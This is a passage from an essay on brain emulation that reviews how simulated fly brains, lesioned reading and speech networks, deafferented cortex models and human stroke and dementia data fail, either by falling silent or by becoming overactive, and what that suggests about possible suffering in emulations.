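
### Two fly models that failed in opposite ways

Without input, the fly model of Shiu and colleagues stays silent however strong its synapses are, because they have no spikes to transmit. Synaptic strength does matter when there is input, and the team tested its effect by raising and lowering it by 30%. The increase reduces the number of excitatory synapses that must act together to fire a resting cell from about 160 to about 120. The stronger version matched 95% of the original model's 164 predictions, and its accuracy against experiments fell only from 91% to 88%. The weaker version was 85% accurate, but its water-sensing neurons lost much of their ability to activate the motor neuron for feeding. The team also made inhibitory synapses 50% weaker or stronger relative to excitatory ones, and accuracy was still 88% or 89%.

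These results suggest that the model tolerates an error in its one adjustable setting. But they provide little evidence about runaway activity, because the team altered the sensory input to compensate for each change in synaptic strength. For example, when they weakened the synapses, they made the sugar-sensing neurons fire faster. If an emulation's makers didn't know about an error, they wouldn't compensate for it.

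Shuffling the connection weights did far more damage than scaling them. When Shiu and colleagues shuffled the weights at random, keeping the same overall mix of strong and weak ones, sugar activated the feeding motor neuron in only 1 of 100 simulations, whereas it did so every time with the correct weights.

An earlier model of the same animal went wrong in the opposite direction. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *A Single-Cell Level and Connectome-Derived Computational Model of the Drosophila Brain*, built a network of 20,089 neurons from images of single cells, each taken from a different fly. They used software to fit the images into a standard brain, then inferred the wiring from how close the cells' branches came to one another. They also gave each neuron a weak, fluctuating current, which by itself made it fire only about once every four minutes.

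That was enough to trigger seizure-like activity. When excitatory and inhibitory synapses had the same basic strength, the average firing rate across the whole brain reached nearly 100 spikes per second within one second. To suppress this, the team tried making inhibition up to 100 times as strong as excitation. This lowered the average rate and delayed the seizure-like activity but did not prevent it, and once it began, it never stopped.

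Huang and colleagues suggest two reasons why inhibition failed. Some excitatory neurons received little inhibition, so strengthening it hardly affected them. Many inhibitory neurons mostly inhibited one another, which limited how much inhibition reached the rest of the network.

Short-term depression, the temporary weakening of a synapse after use, worked better. The team applied it to every synapse and set inhibition at 10 times the strength of excitation. When synapses took longer than about an eighth of a second to recover, the network spent at most half its time in surges, and most surges ended within a few seconds. The same settings failed in a network with the same neurons and synapses but randomly rewired connections. Something about how a real fly's brain is wired evidently helps keep it stable, provided that its synapses weaken with use.

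One model stayed silent and the other became overactive, although both represented a fruit fly with simple integrate-and-fire neurons. Background noise explains part of the difference, because the silent model, which came later, has none. The treatment of glutamate probably explains another part. Huang and colleagues treated it as excitatory, which made about 54% of the neurons with modelled outputs excitatory. Shiu and colleagues treated it as inhibitory, which would have made only 19% of those same neurons excitatory. The models also differ in their wiring and synapses, so nobody can attribute the whole difference to glutamate. Each of these choices was a reasonable guess at the time, and the fly's biology did not determine which way the models failed.

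Newer simulations are weaker evidence on this question, because modellers usually tune them before presenting them. Mineault, reviewing the fly simulations of 2026, treats this tuning as a standard step. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, where recordings from the animal exist, modellers adjust the settings until the simulation reproduces the animal's firing rates, spike timing and responses to interference.

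A tuned model that fires normally is no evidence that errors are harmless, because its makers would have changed the settings if it had fired abnormally. It may also contain errors that tuning cannot find. Zanichelli and colleagues note that recordings of ordinary activity often fit more than one combination of settings. Two simulations could match the same recordings but behave quite differently in an unrecorded situation, such as an injury.

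### Single cells with the wrong settings

Individual neurons can also fail in either direction. Hudson and Prinz (2010), in *Conductance Ratios and Cellular Identity*, analysed a database of simulated neurons based on cells from the ganglion that drives a crustacean's stomach. Each simulated neuron is more detailed than those in the brain models above and has eight conductances, which measure how readily different kinds of current flow through its membrane. The database includes every combination of six values for each conductance, from zero to a realistic maximum, for a total of 6⁸ (1,679,616) neurons.

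None of these cells receives any input, but more than 200,000 produce single spikes at regular intervals. Another 392,398 fire in rhythmic bursts that take up less than a twentieth of each cycle, and others have longer or irregular bursts. At least 35% of the database is therefore active. The simpler neurons in the model of Shiu and colleagues lack the currents that let a cell fire by itself.

The database covers all combinations evenly, while errors in an emulation would cluster around the values its makers believed to be right, so these proportions are not the odds that a real error would silence a cell. The database is more useful for tracing what a particular change does. In fast-firing cells, setting both the sodium conductance and one of the potassium conductances very low makes the cell silent. Setting both very high broadens each spike and slows firing, so in these cells even a large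 excess of both doesn't produce overactivity.

The balance between conductances often matters more than any single value. Hudson and Prinz found that, among cells with the same kind of activity, some pairs of conductances tended to rise together or change in opposite directions. Selecting only the cells that fit one of these relationships raised the share with the desired activity from 18% to 53%. Living neurons of the same type can have very different conductances in different animals and still behave alike, which suggests that each animal's conductances compensate for one another. An emulation that combined conductances measured in different animals could lose that compensation, even if every measurement were perfect.

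### Errors that come from the time step

A simulation can also become overactive even when all its biological settings are correct. The simplest schemes give every spike within a time step the same time. If the steps last one millisecond, two neurons that should fire at 10.2 and 10.8 milliseconds both fire at 11.

When inputs reach a cell at slightly different moments, some of the voltage from the earlier ones leaks away before the later ones arrive. When they arrive together, their effects add up in full, and the cell is more likely to reach its threshold. Cells that share many inputs then tend to fire in the same step, and they pass the false synchrony on to their own targets. According to Linssen and Koene, the effect gradually disappears as the time step gets smaller. Modellers can therefore check for it by halving the step and seeing whether the synchrony weakens, which takes roughly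 twice the computation. The macaque simulations used steps of a tenth of a millisecond and an exact solution for the voltage between spikes.

In a simulation by Huang and colleagues, inhibition sometimes made cells fire. Inhibitory synapses in their model pull a cell's voltage towards −70 millivolts. The pull weakens as the voltage approaches −70 and vanishes there, so in a living cell this kind of inhibition could not drive the voltage any lower. But the simulation applied the pull at full strength for a whole time step, instead of weakening it as the voltage approached −70. In cells with a huge number of inhibitory inputs, this carried the voltage far below −70. On a later step, the same synapses pulled it back up past −70, and sometimes past the firing threshold at −45.

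The team fixed this by limiting the voltage change in one step to 25 millivolts. Without this limit, the most heavily inhibited cells in the network could have fired because of the inputs that should have kept them quiet. In an emulation, that could release or suppress whatever those cells normally held back, depending on their connections.

### Why a high firing rate is not evidence of pain

A high firing rate is not evidence of pain, so runaway activity does not support the suffering argument. The macaque model fired at extreme rates, but it contains only visual areas and has no pathway for signals from injured tissue. Aversive signals can also reduce activity, as bitter taste did in the fly's feeding circuit. A signal's meaning to an animal depends on which cells are active, when they fire and what they are connected to, none of which an average rate measures.

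Extreme activity can disable a function as completely as silence does. A neuron already firing near its maximum can barely respond to more input. If most of a network's neurons are in this condition, a touch, a burn and a memory would all have much the same effect on it, so it could barely represent any of them. An emulation with all its neurons in this condition might therefore suffer no more than a silent one, unless suffering depends on the amount of activity.

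Partial overactivity is harder to dismiss. In the macaque model, the instability depended on particular loops between excitatory cells, especially in layer 5, and the group had to correct those two frontal areas first. A comparable loop in a human emulation might include circuits for fear or pain. If it became overactive while the rest of the brain was still working, the result could resemble irritation in a patient, with organised circuits responding to a signal that had no outside cause. How long this lasted would depend on how fast the activity spread. The untuned fly network reached its extreme in less than a second.

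Better models might spend more time in that intermediate condition. With short-term depression, the fly network's surges ended after a few seconds, and between them it returned to quieter and more varied firing. Mechanisms that stop an emulation from saturating could therefore let it go in and out of overactivity many times without falling silent. This weakens the silence argument's claim that few errors fall between harmless and fatal. The range between those extremes looks narrow in crude models, but it probably widens as modellers add the features that keep real brains stable.

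## How random, structured and systematic damage differ in model networks

The models in the last section went wrong by accident. Other researchers have deliberately damaged working networks, which makes it easier to see what each kind of damage does. Some damage leads to lost output, where the network produces nothing usable, and some leads to false output, where it produces something definite but wrong. Lost output is comparable to a negative symptom and false output to a positive one, though a wrong word is not unpleasant in itself.

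### Scattered damage to a network that reads

Hinton and Shallice (1991), in *Lesioning an 'attractor' network*, trained a small artificial network to turn printed words into meanings and then damaged it. They wanted to explain deep dyslexia, a reading disorder that follows brain damage, in which a patient might read "river" aloud as "ocean". Damage to almost any part of the network produced the same pattern of mistakes. Plaut and Shallice (1993), in *Deep dyslexia*, repeated the experiment with six designs and counted how often each kind of failure occurred.

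The units in these networks are much simpler than neurons, and each holds a number between 0 and 1. Letters activate one layer, which activates a middle layer, which activates 68 units that each stand for a feature of meaning, such as having legs or being made of wood. In most designs, a separate group of clean-up units exchanges signals with the meaning units and pulls a roughly correct pattern towards the exact meaning of a known word. The vocabulary is 40 short words.

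Plaut and Shallice deleted a random share of the connections between two layers and repeated each lesion 20 times, choosing different connections each time. They counted a response only if the pattern of meaning was close to that of one known word and clearly closer to it than to any other, and they counted anything else as no response. The table below shows the results, in per cent, after they deleted 30% of one set of connections. The first three rows come from the design most like the original, and the last comes from a design with fewer units but every possible connection between layers.

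| Connections damaged | Correct | Wrong word | No response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letters to middle layer | 21.9 | 11.8 | 66.3 |
| Middle layer to meaning | 42.9 | 4.1 | 53.0 |
| Clean-up units to meaning | 74.9 | 0.4 | 24.7 |
| Letters to middle layer, fully connected design | 38.1 | 31.5 | 30.4 |

When the damage was next to the letters, wrong words made up between 8% and 51% of all failures, depending on the design. In five of the six designs, the network gave no response much more often than it gave a wrong word. Most of the wrong words were related to the correct ones. In the first design, 78% of the wrong words that followed damage next to the letters shared a letter with the correct word, belonged to the same category, or both, compared with 48% if words were picked at random.

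Attractors explain why the network so often produced a real word. "Cat" and "cot" look nearly the same but mean quite different things, and similar inputs tend to produce similar outputs. Training overcomes this by giving each meaning a wide basin of attraction, which is the set of starting patterns that end up at that meaning. "Cat" and "cot" can then start close together but in different basins. Damage moves the starting pattern or the edge of a basin, so "cat" may start in the basin for "cot". The undamaged connections then work as usual and turn a slightly wrong pattern into the complete meaning of "cot". The false output therefore comes from the part of the network that still works, as in Jackson's account of positive symptoms.

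If that is right, damage should produce wrong words only when working attractors lie further along the pathway. Plaut and Shallice found this. In a design whose only attractors were in the middle layer, deleting 30% of the connections after that layer left 14.1% of responses correct and produced no wrong words. They also extended the first design with a second stage that turned meanings into sounds and had its own attractors. Damage to the clean-up connections for meaning had hardly ever produced wrong words before, but now did so at a substantial rate. Damage to the clean-up connections for sound, the last in the pathway, very rarely produced wrong words, although the network still got about half the words right.

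Nearly every brain region feeds into further processing, so a fault early in one pathway would leave plenty of intact circuitry to turn a corrupted signal into a definite output. But each of these lesions damaged only one set of connections. Random errors in an emulation would be scattered across all the sets, including those that form the attractors, so lost output is probably more likely than the table suggests.

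Very light damage often has no effect. Plaut and Shallice describe a still smaller reading network from 1986, in which removing any one middle unit made only 1.4% of responses wrong. This is graceful degradation, in which performance declines gradually as damage accumulates. But 59% of the wrong responses were the exact meaning of some other word. The silence argument is right that networks can absorb small errors, but the errors they don't absorb don't necessarily result in silence.

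A network can also still be active when it gives no response. Hinton and Shallice cut every connection from the meaning units to the clean-up units, and their network then failed to respond to 60% of words. In 92% of those failures, the activity was still closer to the correct category than to any of the other four, compared with 20% expected by chance. The network had most of the meaning but not enough to produce a word. An emulation that failed to answer a question might be in a similar state.

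A network can produce false output without being damaged. *Attractor dynamics in word recognition* compared patients with healthy people who saw degraded words, and found the same mixture of visual and semantic mistakes in both groups. A network also made this mixture of mistakes, whether the researchers damaged it or degraded its input. An emulation with perfect wiring and a crude virtual eye might therefore misperceive things much as a damaged one would.

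Linssen and Koene expected missed synapses to erase or distort memories. If memories are attractors, as many models assume, the emulation could distort a memory by recalling a complete and plausible neighbouring one in its place. That might be confusing without being painful. It would be worse if a harmless sight or memory fell into the basin of a frightening one, but nothing in these networks indicates that frightening states have wider basins than others.

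### Pruning that produces words in silence

Unlike the reading networks, which misread words they were shown, a network built by the Yale psychiatrists Ralph Hoffman and Thomas McGlashan produced words when it had no input. *Schizophrenia as a Disorder of Developmentally Reduced Synaptic Connectivity* (McGlashan and Hoffman, 2000) describes it as a model of how people follow continuous speech. Everyday speech is full of ambiguous sounds, and listeners use the preceding words to work out the next one. The network's working memory does something similar, using expectations learned from a training set of grammatical sentences.

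The two researchers fed it phonetically degraded speech and counted the words it identified. They then removed connections from the working memory, weakest first, whether excitatory or inhibitory. Since a strong connection presumably needs many synapses, they expressed the damage as an estimated share of synapses lost:

- Up to 30%, the network identified more words than before.
- Above 35%, it identified progressively fewer.
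- Above 40%, it also began to produce words during silence, which they called hallucinations.
- With still more pruning, it produced fewer of these words.

The last step fits a pattern suggested earlier, in which a growing error first adds activity and then stops it. An emulation missing half its synapses might produce more false output than one missing 80%.

When the team removed whole units instead of connections, a moderate loss again helped, but even an excessive loss never produced words in silence. Both kinds of damage reduce wiring, but removing connections leaves every cell in place with less input from the others to constrain it, which may explain the difference. If so small a network is any guide, missed synapses in a connectome would be more likely to cause hallucinations than missed cells.

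*Replication of a computer model of auditory hallucinations in schizophrenia* found the same sequence in a network of the same type. Detection rose from 68% of words to a peak of 91% when 60% of the synapses had been pruned, then fell. Hallucinations became more frequent between 80% and 95% pruning. These thresholds are much higher than the original ones. The replication may have measured pruning by the number of connections removed. If so, the two sets of thresholds could be closer than they look, because removing the weakest 60% of connections removes far less than 60% of their total strength.

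Attractors probably explain these results too. In *Neural Network Models of Schizophrenia*, Hoffman and McGlashan (2001) describe removing weak, long-distance connections from a separate memory network. The network broke into small groups of units, which developed stable patterns called "parasitic" attractors that intruded into the activity of the whole. The speech network may have failed in a similar way, with the remaining connections in its working memory causing it to settle into a word because there was too little input from elsewhere to prevent it.

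This pruning was scattered but not random, because it removed the weakest connections first. A modeller who discarded every faint connection in a connectome as probable noise would apply almost the same rule. Missing synapses at random might have a different effect.

McGlashan and Hoffman also eliminated the hallucinations by changing the excitability of all the memory units, but this did not improve the network's poor performance on real speech. Near the threshold, a small change in excitability could switch the false words on or off. In an emulation, a slightly wrong firing threshold could therefore make otherwise harmless gaps in the wiring cause false perceptions, or hide the effect of serious gaps.

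The model has only 148 neuron-like elements, according to *Drs. Hoffman and McGlashan Reply*, which responds to a critic who thought it too simple. Its designers also built it to explain hallucinated voices, and would presumably have looked for another model if it had never produced any. The same is true of the reading networks built to explain deep dyslexia. These experiments show that scattered damage can cause false output, but they are much weaker evidence of how often it would do so in a network not chosen to produce such output.

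### Losing an input, with fixed synapses

If a structured error removes a pathway, the regions it supplied lose some or all of their input. *Homeostatic Synaptic Plasticity Can Explain Post-traumatic Epileptogenesis in Chronically Isolated Neocortex* (Houweling, Bazhenov and colleagues, 2005) simulated this in a patch of cortex with 5,000 excitatory and 1,250 inhibitory cells. The model cells are more detailed than integrate-and-fire neurons, with several types of ion channel and separate compartments for the dendrites and the cell body.

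With its normal outside input, the patch fired irregularly, with excitatory cells firing about 5 times a second and inhibitory cells about 10. When the team removed all outside input but left the synapses unchanged, the rates fell to 0.7 and 0.2. Only 13% of the excitatory cells still fired, and they did so because their resting voltages happened to be unusually high.

Living cortex behaves similarly at first. Slabs of cat cortex are typically silent just after surgeons cut them off from the rest of the brain. In the model, the inhibitory cells lost activity along with the excitatory ones, but the loss of inhibition didn't release activity because too little excitation remained, as in the fly model.

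### The same loss when synapses can adjust

*The Self-Tuning Neuron* (Turrigiano, 2008) defines homeostatic synaptic scaling as a process in which a neuron adjusts the strength of all its excitatory synapses up or down to stabilise its firing. Because of this process, a real neuron that has been too quiet for a while becomes more sensitive to whatever input it still receives.

Strengthening the remaining synapses usually helps a network compensate for lost ones. *Firing rate homeostasis counteracts changes in stability of recurrent neural networks* models the loss of synapses in Alzheimer's disease by removing 30% of the connections between excitatory cells. Without compensation, the network becomes less sensitive to small disturbances. Full compensation raises the strength of each remaining synapse from 1.4 to 2.02 millivolts. This returns their combined strength to 101% of the original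 (0.7 × 2.02 / 1.4), and the network recovers its normal behaviour. When the model limits each synapse to 1.68 millivolts, the combined strength reaches only 84%.

Houweling and colleagues applied a similar rule to their isolated patch. For every 1% that the synapses between excitatory cells strengthened, the inhibitory synapses onto those cells weakened by 0.5%, until the excitatory cells again averaged 5 spikes a second. At a 60% increase in excitatory strength, the excitatory cells still fired only 0.9 times a second. At 63%, bursts lasting 200 to 400 milliseconds began to sweep through the network. At 72%, the average was back to 5.0 spikes a second, as in the intact patch, but the cells now fired together in a burst about every two seconds and were mostly quiet in between.

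To find out why, the team reduced the network to two equations:

τ_X dX/dt = −X + (1 − X)(I + W R f(X))

dR/dt = (1 − R)/τ_R − U R f(X)

X is the average voltage of the excitatory cells, on a scale from 0 to 1, and f(X) is the rate at which they fire. I is the outside input, and W is the strength of the synapses between the cells. R is the share of transmitter available at those synapses. Each spike uses up a fraction U of the available transmitter, here 5%, which recovers with a time constant τ_R of 750 milliseconds. The voltage responds much faster, with a time constant τ_X of 10 milliseconds.

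In the healthy state, the cells fire 10 times a second and get about three-quarters of their excitation from outside. Removing this outside input, by setting I to zero, reduces the rate to 0.7 spikes a second. Multiplying W by 2.5 hardly changes this. When W reaches 3.85 times its original value, the steady state becomes unstable and the network starts to cycle. The cells excite one another until they fire about 160 times a second, which depletes the transmitter and ends the burst. They then stay quiet until the transmitter recovers enough for another burst. When W is 4.01 times its original value, the average firing rate is back to 10 spikes a second. The network has a quiet state and an overactive one, like the bistable networks described earlier, and the depletion and recovery of transmitter keep switching it between them.

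Bursts appeared only after severe damage. When the patch lost less than 80% of its outside input, the same rule restored normal, irregular firing.

Fröhlich, Bazhenov and Sejnowski (2008), in *Pathological Effect of Homeostatic Synaptic Scaling on Network Dynamics*, studied damage that was scattered over cells. They halved the outside input to a random subset of the 100 cells in their model, then let the excitatory synapses adjust in small steps:

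ΔG = ε(f* − f)G

G is the strength of a synapse, f is the current average firing rate, f* is the target of 5 spikes a second, and ε is a rate of 0.05. Each synapse grows more the further the network is below its target, and stops growing when the network reaches it.

The average firing rate recovered however many cells the team had deprived of input. When 60% of the cells had lost half their input, the restored activity was almost normal. At 80%, the whole network fired in slow, synchronised waves. At 90%, the average was 5.02 spikes a second, against 5.03 before the damage, but the waves came about once a second and individual cells fired in bursts. The team found that this severely impaired information transmission. *Homeostatic Recovery of a Partially Deafferented Neocortical Network* (Fröhlich, Bazhenov and colleagues, 2007) reports that with more than about 70% of cells deprived, even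 cells that had been silent before the damage became active.

Both models have a threshold of lost input beyond which bursting starts, but the threshold differs between them. In one, it is reached by halving the input to between 60% and 80% of cells, which removes roughly 30% to 40% of the total. The patch built by Houweling and colleagues tolerated almost twice that loss. Nobody could use either figure to predict when an emulation would start bursting.

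The model resembles living cortex fairly well. In two cats, isolated slabs that had fallen silent showed slow waves and clustered firing when recordings began four or five days later, though never a clear-cut seizure. Scaling may not be the only cause, since injured cells also sprout new connections. One experiment seems to count against the theory. When researchers used a toxin to block firing in isolated cortex, it became less prone to epileptic activity, although complete silence should have produced the strongest scaling. Houweling and colleagues suggest that scaling may need some residual firing to work.

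### Would a damaged emulation stay quiet or rebound?

Neither group was writing about emulations, so the following is inferred from their models. If an emulation lost a major input and its synapses were fixed, the deprived regions would tend to go quiet and stay quiet. If its synapses could adjust as real ones do, those regions might recover, or they might rebound into overactivity. The fly models described earlier mostly have fixed synaptic strengths, which is one more reason to expect them to go quiet when they fail. A viable human emulation would need wiring that changes with use, so it could probably rebound into overactivity.

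The processes behind a rebound take hours to days in mice and up to several weeks in monkeys, according to *Multiscale effects of excitatory-inhibitory homeostasis in lesioned cortical networks*. A test run of ten simulated minutes would therefore show only the initial quiet, and an emulation could pass every early test and begin to burst long afterwards. At the speed of the Fudan simulation, 1/120th of natural speed, one simulated day would take four months to run.

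Even with fixed synapses, modellers can cause the problem themselves. If some input is missing and they strengthen the remaining synapses until the firing rates look right, they are doing by hand what scaling does in a cell. Houweling and colleagues changed their model's synapses this way, in small steps, and the network reached the correct average rate but its activity was abnormal.

Restoring the missing input could also be risky. *Homeostatic role of heterosynaptic plasticity* points out that if activity drops only temporarily, synapses that strengthened in the meantime can leave neurons over-excitable when the input returns. An emulation that ran for a simulated week without a virtual body and was then connected to one might respond far too strongly to ordinary touch or sound.

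The outcome also depends on which kind of plasticity the modellers include. When Houweling and colleagues adjusted the cells' intrinsic excitability through their ion channels and left the synapses alone, the deprived network always returned to irregular firing. *The interplay between homeostatic synaptic scaling and homeostatic structural plasticity* considers networks in which silenced neurons lose synapses, and proposes that strengthening the remaining ones may restore enough activity for the cells to rewire instead. An emulation that included the synapse loss but not the strengthening could lose connections because it was quiet, and become quieter still.

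Bursting also differs from producing a false word, because a burst that involves every cell carries little information, while a wrong word or a parasitic attractor is a specific pattern. If suffering needs organised activity, a rebound that stayed below the bursting threshold could matter more than one that crossed it, since the restored regions could again take part in the rest of the brain's activity.

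### Wrong signs and wrong strengths

Systematic errors in an emulation would often involve mistaking cells that excite their targets for cells that inhibit them, or the reverse. Electron microscopy does not show a cell's transmitter directly, so modellers must infer it, usually with software that classifies synapses by their appearance. Zanichelli and colleagues describe one alternative, expansion microscopy, which swells the tissue until a light microscope can resolve synapses and keeps molecular labels that identify their properties. Until such methods cover whole brains, some cells will be assigned the wrong transmitter.

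A wrong label is more serious than a missing cell. Omitting an inhibitory cell removes some inhibition from its targets, while labelling it excitatory also adds excitation. For example, if a modeller mislabelled the three inhibitory neurons that restrain grooming in the fly, those neurons would help to cause grooming instead of preventing it.

It would be natural to expect mislabelling to make a network overactive, but that depends on which cells get the wrong label. Suppose that 80% of a network's cells are excitatory, as in both cortical models above, and that each inhibitory synapse is 5 times as strong as an excitatory one. (The 5 is invented, though it is not unusual for a model.) If every cell fires at the same rate and makes the same number of synapses, the average input per synapse, in units of one excitatory synapse, is

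0.8 − 0.2 × 5 = −0.2

so inhibition slightly outweighs excitation, and input from outside keeps the network going. Each mislabelled inhibitory cell changes its contribution from −5 to +1, a gain of 6. If a fraction p of the inhibitory cells are mislabelled, the average becomes −0.2 + 1.2p. Mislabelling one inhibitory cell in six brings it to zero, and any more makes excitation outweigh inhibition.

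Now suppose that the software mislabels 5% of all cells, regardless of type. Each mislabelled excitatory cell changes from +1 to −5, and excitatory cells outnumber inhibitory ones four to one. The average therefore falls from −0.2 to −0.38, which nearly doubles the net inhibition. Labelling errors that affect both types at the same rate would tend to quiet this network, while errors confined to inhibitory cells would excite it. In a brain with more inhibitory cells than excitatory ones, which some fly models assume, errors at the same rate in both types would have the opposite effect.

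These are averages, and individual circuits could do the opposite. A network that became quieter overall could still contain a few circuits that had lost the cells that inhibit them. In the fly model, for example, reversing the glutamate rule both removed a function and added false responses.

The other common systematic error is to make all synapses too strong or too weak. The effect depends on what else is wrong. When Houweling and colleagues strengthened excitation and weakened inhibition in their intact patch, the firing rate changed but the activity stayed irregular. In the patch without outside input, going well beyond the adjustment needed to restore normal rates could make the cells fire continuously at about 50 spikes a second. This happened with excitatory synapses 160% stronger and inhibitory ones 80% weaker.

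Excess scaling could also hold the excitatory cells at such a high voltage that their sodium channels stayed shut. A neuron can't fire again until those channels reopen, so too much excitation eventually silences it. A modeller who saw no spikes from such a cell might conclude that its input was too weak and strengthen its synapses further, which would worsen the excess excitation.

### Results by kind of error

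The kind of error influences the outcome but does not fully determine it. In the table, "strength of evidence" means how well the experiments establish each result in models. The evidence in every row would be weaker if used to predict what would happen in a human emulation.

| Kind of error | Damage | Typical result in models | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Connections deleted from one stage of a reading network | Mostly no response; some wrong but related words if attractors further along still work | Moderate: Plaut and Shallice found it in six designs, all with 40 words |
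| Scattered, weakest connections first | Connections pruned from a speech network | Better performance, then worse, then words in silence, then fewer of them | Weak to moderate: one replication, but very small networks built to explain hallucinations |
| Structured, fixed synapses | All outside input removed from a patch of cortex | Near-silence | Fairly strong: the model matches newly isolated cortex in animals |
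| Structured, adjustable synapses | Outside input partly or wholly removed | Recovery after moderate loss, synchronised bursts after severe loss | Moderate: two models agree on the pattern but not on the threshold |
| Systematic, wrong sign | Glutamate rule reversed in the fly model | Some functions lost and some false responses added | Weak: one model, and the arithmetic above uses invented values |
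| Systematic, wrong strength | Excitation raised and inhibition lowered throughout | Altered firing rates in an intact network; constant firing or blocked cells in one without input | Moderate for the direction, weak for the size of error needed |

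## What brain damage and brain stimulation take away and add in people

Unlike model networks, patients can often describe what a fault feels like, and neurologists have followed enough of them to estimate how often each symptom occurs. For an emulation, it matters whether the damage behind a symptom added something or only removed something, and whether the addition is unpleasant. No injury matches an emulation error exactly, but a stroke is fairly similar to a structured error, dementia somewhat resembles scattered errors, and an electric current in the cortex is probably the closest people come to experiencing spurious activity.

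### What a stroke removes and what it adds

A stroke kills part of the brain when an artery blocks or bursts, and its first effects are mostly losses. *Estimates of the prevalence of acute stroke impairments and disability in a multiethnic population* (Lawrence, Coshall and colleagues, 2001) reports a weak arm in 77% of patients on a south London stroke register and a weak leg in 72%. Roughly half of stroke patients lose some sensation, though the figure depends on how careful the testing is. About a third have trouble speaking or understanding speech.

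Additions are less common. Stangeland, Orgeta and Bell (2018), in *Poststroke psychosis*, pooled the available studies and estimated that about 5% of stroke patients have hallucinations and about 5% have delusions. The table lists these figures with rough estimates for other symptoms. The numbers come from different groups of patients, and one person can appear in several rows.

| Effect | Rough share of stroke patients | Lost or added | Usual valence |
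|---|---|---|---|
| Weak arm | 77% | Lost | None in itself |
| Reduced sensation | About half | Lost | None in itself |
| Language loss | About a third | Lost | Often frustrating |
| Spasticity (muscles that tighten when stretched) | About a quarter | Added | Uncomfortable, sometimes painful |
| Seizures | 5–10% | Added | Varies, and many patients are unconscious |
| Central pain | 3–14% | Added | Unpleasant |
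| Hallucinations | About 5% | Added | Varies |
| Delusions | About 5% | Added | Often distressing |
| Mania | Under 2% | Added | Elated or irritable |

Central pain is the clearest case of damage that adds suffering. It follows injury to the pathways that carry touch, temperature and pain through the brain and spinal cord. Patients often feel it in a part of the body that has lost normal sensation, so a single lesion can both remove sensation and add pain in the same place.

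Estimates of the frequency of central post-stroke pain vary about fivefold. In the largest study, which *Pharmacotherapies for Central Post-Stroke Pain* cites, 2.7% of 15,754 patients had central pain a year after their stroke. The same article cites a systematic review with a pooled figure of 11%. *Opioids in Post-stroke Pain* describes a population-based study in which 3.5% of patients definitely had central pain and 5.8% had it definitely or probably. Bashir, Abdullahi and colleagues (2017), in *Central Poststroke Pain*, diagnosed it in 6 of 120 stroke survivors (5%) in Kano, Nigeria. The highest and most recent figure comes from Gulati, Sara and colleagues (2026), who screened 720 hospital patients in *Prevalence and Clinical Patterns of Central Post-stroke Pain Syndrome* and found it in 100, or 13.9%.

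Part of the disagreement is over what to count. *Pain Following Stroke* points out that stroke patients also get shoulder pain, muscle pain and headaches, and that many already had chronic pain before the stroke. Including all of these can raise the share of patients in pain to 30% or 40%. Most of that extra pain is weak evidence about emulations. A paralysed shoulder, for example, hurts because of what happens to the joint and muscles, so an emulation would need a fairly detailed virtual body to have the same problem.

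However, a rate for all stroke patients understates the risk for those whose stroke damaged the pathways that carry pain. If about half of patients lose sensation, and only they can develop central pain, a range of 3–14% overall becomes 6–28% among them. Most of these patients would still lose sensation without developing central pain.

Central pain often starts late. In the pooled data, only 31% of affected patients developed it within a month of the stroke. This delay would fit the slow rebound that Houweling and colleagues simulated, in which neurons deprived of input gradually become too sensitive. The mechanism of central pain is still uncertain, however. If something similar happened in an emulation with adjustable synapses, the losses would appear at once and the pain would start weeks later.

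Hallucinations are harder to classify as pleasant or unpleasant. Some people who lose their sight see patterns, faces or small figures, a condition called Charles Bonnet syndrome. Many know the images are unreal and find them curious or annoying, while others find them frightening. So if 5% of patients hallucinate after a stroke, the share who are distressed by it may be smaller.

Depression and anxiety, the most common unpleasant states after a stroke, are missing from the table because they don't fit its columns. About a third of patients become depressed at some stage, and perhaps a quarter have marked anxiety. The lesion may contribute directly, but many of these patients also have good reason to be miserable, having lost their speech, their job or the use of a hand. Suffering over such losses can occur without any circuit misfiring, but only if the mind still works well enough to notice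 the loss and care about it.

Stroke patients can generally still feel negative emotions. *Internally and externally generated emotions in people with acquired brain injury* describes patients with damage to the right half of the brain, whom neurologists had traditionally considered less able to feel such emotions. Researchers could still induce them, both with external prompts and by having the patients generate the feelings themselves. An emulation with a comparable fault might also be able to feel distress about ordinary things, including its own condition.

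### Quiet areas far from the damage

In 1914 the neurologist Constantin von Monakow coined the term diaschisis for a loss of function in parts of the brain that an injury has left intact. It is the counterpart of release. If a stroke destroys the source of the signals that keep an area active, and those signals are mostly excitatory, the area goes quiet. The isolated patch of cortex in Houweling and colleagues' model also went quiet when it lost its outside input.

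The best-known example involves the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain that helps coordinate movement. Each half of the cortex sends excitatory signals through the brainstem to the opposite half of the cerebellum. After a large stroke in one half of the cortex, scans often show reduced blood flow and energy use in the opposite half of the cerebellum, even though its tissue is alive and its arteries are open. The patient may notice nothing, and there is no reason to think the reduced activity is unpleasant.

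Whether a lesion quiets a distant area or releases it depends on the wiring between the two. Most long connections within the cortex are excitatory, so losing them should usually quiet the distant area (diaschisis). Losing excitatory connections elsewhere can have the opposite effect. For example, the subthalamic nucleus, deep in the brain, excites cells that inhibit the circuits for movement. If a stroke destroys it, those inhibitory cells become less active, and the patient's arm and leg on the opposite side of the body may start to fling about uncontrollably. This is rare, as all involuntary movement disorders together follow only a few per cent of strokes.

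An emulation might be especially prone to diaschisis because of how researchers trace wiring. A long nerve fibre crosses far more slices than a short one, so the software has more chances to lose it. Most inhibitory cells in the cortex have short fibres. If the error rate per slice were the same everywhere, the reconstruction would lose a larger share of its long, excitatory connections than of its local, inhibitory ones, and areas would tend to go quiet. Proofreaders could reduce this imbalance by checking the long fibres first.

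### Scattered damage over many years

Alzheimer's disease destroys synapses and cells over much of the brain, so it resembles random error more closely than a stroke does. The resemblance is loose, because the disease begins in areas that support memory and spreads in a fairly regular order. Everyone with the disease loses abilities. Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2016), in *The prevalence of neuropsychiatric symptoms in Alzheimer's disease*, pooled 48 studies to estimate how often mood and behaviour also change.

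| Symptom | Pooled share of patients |
|---|---|
| Apathy | 49% |
| Depression | 42% |
| Aggression or agitation | 40% |
| Anxiety | 39% |
| Delusions | 31% |
| Hallucinations | 16% |
| Euphoria | 7% |

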